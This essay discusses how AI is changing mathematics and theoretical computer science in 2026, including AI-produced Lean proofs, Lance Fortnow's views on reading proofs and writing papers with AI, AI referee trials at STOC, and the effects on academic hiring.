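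Six months later Fermat's Last Theorem had a formal proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude produced it in 11 days, working largely on its own. Buzzard had led a community effort to formalize the theorem since 2024. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he said we learned nothing about mathematics from the result. Fortnow had expected a similar answer to his question.

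But formalization can add understanding, as it did for a theorem by Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist who still had small doubts about his own proof. Slides that Lean (2026) published in June describe how a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections and simplified it along the way, though the team didn't fully understand it at first. Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is." People had to work out the details themselves in that project, however, and they don't gain the same understanding when AI writes millions of lines that nobody reads.

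Fortnow's worry about time has held up worst. Hales estimated that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. By November, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gave instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model could use to verify their own papers. Fortnow had noticed the change by September, when he wrote that people no longer needed to write Lean code themselves. Specialists now worry more about haste. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalization effort but warn that a badly run one would probably do "lasting damage".

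### Lean and complexity theory

In September, Fortnow suggested on Computational Complexity that researchers may have formalized so few theorems from complexity theory because the field's de Bruijn factor is very large. This factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. A commenter reported factors of around 1,000 for some results about Turing machines, the simple model computers that complexity theorists use in their definitions, even though language models did much of the work.

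Fortnow's October 15 post shows where the extra length comes from. It discusses Clemens Lautemann's proof that two quantifiers, "there exist" and "for all", can replace the random choices of a fast algorithm. Suppose that on inputs of length *n* the algorithm uses *n*² random bits and errs with probability at most 1/2^*n*. Lautemann's formula is true if there exist *n*² strings such that, for every string *y*, the algorithm answers yes on at least one of them after its bits are flipped wherever *y* has a 1. If the right answer is no, then for any *n*² strings, a random *y* produces at least one yes with probability at most *n*²/2^*n*. When this is below 1, some *y* produces none, so the formula is false, as it should be.

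Claude could formalize this probability argument without much trouble, although Lean requires separate treatment of short inputs, because with *n*² random bits the bound isn't below 1 for *n* = 2, 3 or 4. The harder step is showing that a computer can flip the bits, run the algorithm and combine the answers in polynomial time, which Fortnow didn't mention when he presented the proof in 2025. Every reader can see that this is true, but in Lean someone has to prove it for an actual Turing machine. Fortnow also tried a definition of polynomial time that avoids machines, but he needed four helper functions before he could define the bit-flipping operation.

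He was right about the work involved but wrong about how long it would hold up AI. Before he published his explanation, OpenAI had released a Lean proof of L = BPL and had a Lean version of its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The ETH refutation followed in October and VP ≠ VNP in November. The length of formal proofs is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was, at least for authors who can use the strongest models.

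The ETH refutation also shows why the typed statement matters. Its Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Either bound refutes ETH, but the paper's exact running time hasn't been verified in Lean. Fortnow pointed out the difference on October 28. He also wrote that he hadn't verified the proof himself, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast".

### "Why read proofs anymore?"

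On November 23 Fortnow and Gasarch published a dialogue with this title on Computational Complexity. It is stylized, full of jokes and only loosely based on a real conversation, so "Lance" may make stronger claims than Fortnow would. The character's argument can still be judged on its merits.

Lance says he can't get excited about reading the new proofs. Neither character has read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Bill says he is waiting for the movie. Bill suggests reasons to read proofs, starting with finding out whether the theorems are correct. Lance replies that most are verified in Lean, and that he isn't the person to check the details of the others.

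This answer works well for the Riemann hypothesis but less well for the October release. According to Xena, around 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with Lean code, and some of that code leaves out the main theorem. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. A reader who relies on Lean has to find out which theorem it verified, or trust someone who has.

Bill also reads proofs to help him prove new theorems. Lance says that anyone with a related conjecture could ask ChatGPT to prove it from the old proof. Bill reads to find questions and student projects as well, but Lance says that the theorem statements are enough for that and that AI may soon supply the questions too.

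Three reasons for reading proofs still hold in some form. Lance says that people mostly read proofs to learn techniques, and sometimes because a proof is beautiful. Bill adds personal enlightenment, which he compares to reading a history of American-Russian relations without planning to write a paper on it. Lance objects that Bill can discuss history with many more people than he can discuss a 3SUM algorithm with. That's true, but it only means that Bill has fewer people to share the enlightenment with.

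Learning techniques is a weaker reason to read proofs than Fortnow admits. He says that people learn techniques to prove new theorems, but then he gives that job to ChatGPT. The reason holds only if there are theorems that AI can't get from existing proofs. Fortnow believes that P versus NP is one of them, and if he is right, somebody still has to know the techniques well enough to see what is missing. Beauty is a similarly weak reason to read AI's proofs, since Fortnow says that AI is no great artist. It is a reason to read old proofs or wait for a human to rewrite the new ones.

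In March, Fortnow saw little value in formalization besides certainty, and by November he had written a character who relied on that certainty to avoid reading proofs. The two positions are compatible. Mathematicians had already studied the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for three decades, so a computer check could remove very little doubt. Certainty is worth much more for hundreds of new proofs that few people have read, so Fortnow's March example was a poor guide to what Lean would soon be used for.

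In October, Fortnow admitted that he had given up on fully understanding several famous results in his field, including the original proof of the PCP theorem, and had trusted the authors and other readers instead. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can check every result they depend on. Lean replaces some of that trust, but unlike Lean, a human expert who had checked a proof could usually also explain it.

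His March question about an incomprehensible proof of P ≠ NP is harder to dismiss, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is now a real example of much the same thing. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge, who found the proof with Claude, released the Lean code with a four-page note and no paper. Fortnow had described this pattern in September, writing that researchers were using Lean as a "time-stamp" to claim a theorem before writing it up in a way people could follow. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof and said they looked forward to work explaining its ideas.

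### Rewriting AI proofs

Some people do read these proofs closely, and they have found simpler arguments and a new consequence, which verifying the theorem doesn't provide. Soon after the ETH refutation, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a proof that aimed for simplicity instead of the best bounds. Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's write-up, which also mentions a consequence that Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed, a slightly faster way to simulate any computation that is allowed to guess. Russell Impagliazzo, Mohan Paturi and Ryan Williams, whom OpenAI had asked to verify and study the proof, set up a site with a discussion blog and a collection of papers.

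Dana Moshkovitz got something similar from the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In her talk abstract on Planet Musings (2026), she mentions two ingredients of independent interest: a simple quadratic function that behaves like a linear one, and a trick with harmonic numbers for bounding a probability. Neither is in the theorem's statement, so someone had to study the proof to find them.

In AI fails' *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes the work it can take to read and check an AI's proof. He gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro two open problems he had posed in 2015, and it made only partial progress. O'Donnell, who works in a different area, suggested that the model first try to prove one of them NP-hard, and it succeeded in nearly an hour. The proof was more than seven pages long. Although the computer scientist works in the problem's field, he couldn't find the intuition behind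 the proof or keep all the notation in his head.

He decided it would be easier to prove the result himself. He had failed when he was younger and had more time, but now he knew which answer to aim for. His proof takes two pages and shows something slightly stronger. He doubts he could have written it without the years he had spent proving related results, and wonders whether he would have put in those years if he could have pressed a button and waited an hour. At the end of the dialogue, Lance and Bill agree that people should still know how to prove simple things, and Lance adds "maybe a few tougher things", but the experience described here suggests that a few may not be enough.

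In a post on Planet Musings, the physicist Matt Strassler complained that most of OpenAI's October papers were long, technical and extremely hard to read. He wrote that the world didn't have enough experts to verify them all and condense them into something useful for human thinkers. He feared that the mathematical sciences would come to a halt if tens of thousands of such papers arrived every month.

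Fortnow was more relaxed about the October papers. He pointed out that humans often write unclear proofs too, especially in early versions, and that a reader who gets stuck can now ask AI for help. He found Claude better than OpenAI's unreleased model at writing up proofs, though perhaps worse at finding them, and he had Claude write a more readable version of the Unique Games proof.

Better writing will help, but the 2015 problem suggests that it won't be enough. Its author thought the AI proof was well written, at least on the surface. He still needed a simpler argument, and finding one took so long that he fell behind on his other work.

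## Writing, refereeing and judging papers

In *AI and Research Papers* (January 5, 2026), Fortnow described how he expected AI to take over the writing of research papers, dividing the change into four phases. Nine months later, readers complained about the writing in OpenAI's October papers.

In the "slop phase", researchers write their own papers and use AI for small jobs, such as correcting grammar or making tables in LaTeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians use. If they ask it to write more, it may make up facts and cite papers that don't exist. Fortnow thought the latest models were much better, but this phase wasn't quite over. In the verification phase, researchers still write the paper and AI looks for mistakes. He advised authors to ask the best model they could get for a critical review, though they didn't have to follow it.

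In the collaborative phase, AI fills in the details of arguments, drafts introductions, makes diagrams and finds citations, and the researcher checks all of it. Fortnow expected that as models improved, researchers would come to trust them "maybe more than they should." This leads to the generation phase, in which the researcher sketches the proof and AI writes the whole paper. At first the researcher touches up the paper, but eventually edits only the instructions.

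Fortnow compared this to LaTeX. By the end of the 1980s most authors trusted LaTeX with the look of their papers, and he expected them to trust AI with the content too, "at higher stakes". The comparison makes the change sound safer than it is, because a false step in a proof can look exactly like a correct one, while bad formatting is easy to see and does no harm to the theorem.

### A paper in eight prompts

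Fortnow had already tried the generation phase in November 2025, after a talk by Eamon Duede, a philosopher of science at Purdue University. Duede argued that if AI made papers easier to write, researchers would publish small results they wouldn't have bothered with before, which he thought would be bad for science. Fortnow disagreed in Computational Complexity's *The Little Theorems* (2025). He wanted people to publish their small results and sort them out later, probably with AI's help.

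Fortnow gave an example of what happens when nobody writes such results down. He once used the fact that being able to ask "Are there at least *k* solutions?" is as useful as being able to ask for the exact number. The proof is a binary search. A formula with 20 variables has at most 1,048,576 solutions, so 21 questions are enough to find the exact number. A referee asked for a reference, but Fortnow couldn't find out who had proved it first, so he cited a paper that mentioned the fact without claiming it. He wrote that researchers still frowned on papers written mostly by AI, but that perhaps they should make exceptions for results that would otherwise go unwritten.

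He had such a result himself, about a complexity class called S₂P. It concerns a table of zeros and ones far too large to write out, although a computer can quickly look up any entry. The table has either a row of all ones or a column of all zeros, but not both, because the row and column would cross. The decision problem is to say which exists, and the search problem is to find it. Jin-Yi Cai had shown that a fast randomized algorithm with an oracle for NP can solve the decision problem, but his algorithm doesn't necessarily find the row or column.

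Fortnow (2025), in *Search versus Decision for S2P*, shows that the search problem is as hard as any problem that always has a solution and whose solutions a computer can check quickly with an NP oracle. He proves this by building a table for any such problem. Each row contains a proposed solution, the answers the oracle supposedly gave while the computer checked it, and evidence for every "yes" answer. Each column is an attempt to refute one of the "no" answers. An entry is 1 if the check succeeds, the evidence is good and the refutation fails, so a row of all ones must contain a correct solution. The decision problem for this table is trivial because a solution always exists, which makes the answer always "row", but finding the row is as hard as solving the original problem.

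On November 25, a day after his post about little theorems, Fortnow (2025) announced on Bluesky that he had "vibe coded" this paper. His full account appears in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a collection of case studies. He used Gemini 3 Pro inside Google Antigravity, a programming environment, because he thinks of LaTeX as code that produces a paper. He needed eight prompts, plus two to produce the PDF. He had expected to guide the model through the main proof, but it found the proof by itself.

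Gemini also made a mistake in a corollary by assuming that S₂P contains a certain other class, which is an open question. Fortnow pointed this out in two sentences, and the model corrected the argument. He caught the error because he knew the area well, and a less expert author might have posted the false proof. The experiment shows that the generation phase was possible in 2025, at least for an easy theorem, but it does not show that authors could stop checking.

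Fortnow compared the process to helping a graduate student with a first paper, but said "it felt wrong, like I cheated somehow." He had felt much the same when he first used LaTeX and his paper looked better than it deserved. After that all papers looked the same, and he wondered whether AI would make them all read the same. His own paper's conclusion promises "new insights into both the structure of the symmetric hierarchy" and a type of search problem, which suggests that AI could have this effect.

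None of this answers Duede's objection about what a flood of minor papers would do to science. Fortnow's reply depends on AI being good at sorting papers as well as writing them, but his experiment tested only the writing.

### AI as a referee

For the verification phase, Fortnow pointed to a trial at the 2026 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the leading conferences in his field. Under STOC's *Experimental Program*, authors could opt in by ticking a box on the submission form and uploading their full paper by November 1, 2025. The organizers tried to send them an AI review within 48 hours, so that they could correct mistakes before the final deadline. The program committee, which decides what to accept, didn't see the reviews. In *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, Woodruff warned that the tool sometimes didn't know "folklore" results, small theorems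 that specialists take for granted and nobody writes up.

Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) explain in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* that the tool used a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which follows several lines of reasoning at once and combines them. Each review summarized the paper and listed possible mistakes and minor corrections. Authors opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted to STOC by the end of the trial, a figure that excludes papers submitted later. Of the authors who answered a survey and let Google publish their feedback, 97% found the review helpful.

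The following June, Google published more detailed figures in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026). Of 124 respondents, 11.6%, or about 14 people, said the tool had found an error in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. One author described a simple bug that had "evaded us for months" and forced the team to change and add seven or eight pages. Only 55.8% said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, but almost everyone wanted to use the tool again, probably because authors know their own proofs well enough to dismiss false alarms quickly. A referee given the same feedback would have to work much harder to find the real errors.

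The surveys recorded authors' opinions, and Google didn't report whether the papers then did better with human referees. That would be hard to learn from this trial, because authors chose whether to take part and most did. Jayaram and colleagues also note that a tool that removes obvious mistakes could make a weak paper look strong, so that referees have to work harder to see that it is weak.

Google later built a more elaborate version that divides a paper into parts, spends more computation on the difficult ones and then combines the reports. In a test on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors, this version found 26 of the errors, while a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16. These numbers don't show how many false alarms it also raised.

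Human referees miss errors too. *Some thoughts on journals, refereeing, and the P vs NP problem* (Allender, 2025), a guest post published on *Computational Complexity* in August 2025, discusses a paper that claimed to prove something even stronger than P ≠ NP. Eric Allender is a complexity theorist and former editor-in-chief of a journal in the field. The paper had appeared in *Frontiers of Computer Science*, a Springer Nature journal, and one of the paper's authors was a deputy editor-in-chief of the journal. The journal's board included experts in complexity theory, but those Allender knew personally told him they had never heard of the paper.

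The paper was about finding values for *n* variables, each with *d* possible values, that satisfy a list of constraints. Trying every combination takes about *dⁿ* steps, and the authors claimed that no algorithm could do substantially better, even if each constraint involved only two variables. Ryan Williams had published a faster algorithm for that case more than twenty years earlier. For 100 variables with 10 possible values each, it takes about 10⁸⁰ steps instead of 10¹⁰⁰, ignoring constant factors. The authors replied that Williams's algorithm uses too much memory, but Allender pointed out that their theorem put no limit on memory. The proof also considered only algorithms that work in one particular way, but Fortnow emphasizes that a proof of P ≠ NP must also rule out methods nobody has thought of.

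Allender and Williams asked the journal to retract the paper. The editor-in-chief refused because he had found no evidence of misconduct, but he agreed to publish an edited version of their comment. Fortnow added a link to the authors' reply "with no endorsement".

An AI review might have caught the gap in the proof, since a reader can find it without knowing other papers. The conflict with Williams's algorithm would have been harder for the STOC tool to catch, because the tool concentrated on whether a paper's own argument was valid. But the journal already had experts it could have asked, so requiring an AI review would have helped only if an editor had to act on it.

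Fortnow predicted in January 2026 that some conferences and journals would start requiring AI reviews alongside human ones that year, especially if they had too many submissions. He was right about the pressure from submissions. According to Jayaram and colleagues, the three largest machine-learning conferences received 45,354 in 2025 and could expect about 74,000 in 2026. One of them, ICML, offered its authors Google's tool in January 2026, but they could decline it, as at STOC. The best example of his prediction is AAAI-26, an AI conference that produced a clearly labeled AI review of every paper submitted to its main track. It met in January 2026, so those reviews were finished before he made the prediction.

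Pangram, a company that detects AI-generated text, estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews for another machine-learning conference, ICLR 2026, against the conference's rules. Fortnow had imagined AI reviews as an extra check, but these replaced human ones.

His remark that human review would remain "for now" suggests that he expected it to disappear eventually. There is some evidence that human review is less reliable than authors would like. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference sent 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. An AI referee could be more consistent than these committees and still be wrong. If many conferences used the same one, they could all make the same mistake.

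### Judging researchers

Universities use papers to decide whom to admit, hire and promote. Fortnow wrote in *How Will We Judge?* (Computational Complexity, November 19, 2026) that AI made these decisions harder because researchers could now produce more papers with less work. He also found it unclear how much credit an author deserved for a theorem that AI had helped prove. He asked whether departments would end up rewarding good prompting and access to the more expensive models.

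Some of these problems are older than AI. Fortnow complained that young researchers already divided their work into the smallest publishable pieces, and quoted a saying that "Deans can't read but they can count." When he chaired a department, he had applicants submit a single paper, though he wasn't sure his colleagues always read it. Theorists also list authors alphabetically, so readers can't tell from the order who did most of the work.

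Authors now often disclose how they used AI, but Fortnow expected them to word these statements carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once departments started to rely on them. Even an honest statement may reveal little. The acknowledgment in his own S₂P paper says that Gemini mostly generated the paper and that "the results are fully due to the author". The theorem was his, but the acknowledgment doesn't mention that the model found the main proof without his help. Readers know this because he published the prompts, which a job applicant would have less reason to do.

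Recommendation letters could explain what an applicant contributed. But computer scientists tend to write the most positive letter they can without lying, so readers have to work out what the praise means. Fortnow said this was now harder because AI seemed to have written many of the letters.

Fortnow recommended two guidelines that a group of theory faculty proposed in response to a report by a Simons Institute working group. Under the first, departments consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on, which the candidate chooses. Under the second, they test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands these works, for example through a blackboard talk or a longer technical interview. He asked why it had taken AI to make the field put quality above quantity.

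The limit removes the incentive to produce dozens of papers, but it doesn't help much with unequal access, because a candidate with a better model can still choose three better theorems. The interview is more useful, because it tests something the candidate can't simply buy. It also changes what departments reward, since someone can understand a proof thoroughly without having found it. In October, Gasarch had asked whether STOC should accept a proof of P ≠ NP if AI had found it and he had only made it readable, but he left the question open. Under these guidelines, a department could give him credit for understanding the proof without deciding who discovered it. The guidelines also give young theorists a practical reason to read proofs closely, even though "Lance" talks in the dialogue about not reading them anymore.

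Fortnow also suggested that AI could make a first pass through applications. He thought it would read them more thoroughly than professors do, especially applications from universities a department knows little about. It could even interview applicants about their research and what they contributed to it. He expected computer science departments to feel "queasy" about this, and they would have good reason to. Jayaram and colleagues warn that authors may learn to game AI reviewers, and job applicants would have at least as much to gain from gaming an AI interviewer.

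Four weeks before Fortnow's post, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss similar questions. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities change their incentives because the relative value of different kinds of mathematical work is changing quickly. It also calls for new publication formats that make room for databases, interactive work and exposition, and recommends giving people credit for taking part in large collaborations. The participants admitted that the changes might mean more work for faculty for a while.

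These recommendations go further than the guidelines Fortnow supported, which mainly change how many works a department looks at and how closely. Under Harvard's approach, someone who spent a year making an AI proof understandable to people should get credit for it, even without a new theorem. This would be fairer if AI finds more of the theorems. But it would make candidates harder to compare, and departments that used to count papers may not have the time or expertise to judge such work well.

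### Advice to young researchers

In his February reply to the worried reader, Fortnow advised them to "embrace mathematics research but be ready to pivot as AI evolves." He pointed out that people become mathematicians for different reasons, because they enjoy new ideas, good questions, the struggle to prove a theorem, or teaching. He expected AI to change all of these. He wrote that mathematics might be about to advance faster than ever, and asked how anyone could not want to be there to see it. If it wasn't, he argued, mathematics would need new people even more.

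This is a good argument that mathematics will stay interesting, but it leads to the same choice whatever happens and doesn't address whether anyone will pay for mathematics. Fortnow's evidence on that question is discouraging, at least for computer science. Every year he counts the pages of faculty job advertisements in the November issues of *CRA News*, a newsletter for computing researchers. In 2025 he counted 27 pages, 69% fewer than the year before and 83% below the 2022 peak, which implies about 87 pages in 2024 and 159 in 2022.

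His forecast for theoretical computer scientists on November 11, 2026, was more practical and somewhat less gloomy than those numbers. Fewer students were enrolling in computer science, which should have reduced demand for professors, but he saw quite a few departments advertising several positions. He thought new AI degree programs might be the reason. Most of the hiring was at universities with large endowments and the main state universities, while many others had cut back or stopped. He expected the strongest students to find good jobs and the next group to have more trouble than in the past. A candidate might find it easier to get a job at a top university than at a middling one.

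He told applicants to discuss AI in both their research and teaching statements, make a short video about their work and contact professors they knew directly. This advice makes "be ready to pivot" more concrete, since departments need people to teach the new AI courses, but it mostly helps those who still want to become professors.

In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, siddevic explains that uncertainty about the field contributed to a decision not to look for a postdoctoral position after a PhD. Academic careers depend on papers, and siddevic believes papers are losing their value faster than universities can find another way to judge research. siddevic predicts up to three tumultuous years before the community works out what to do.
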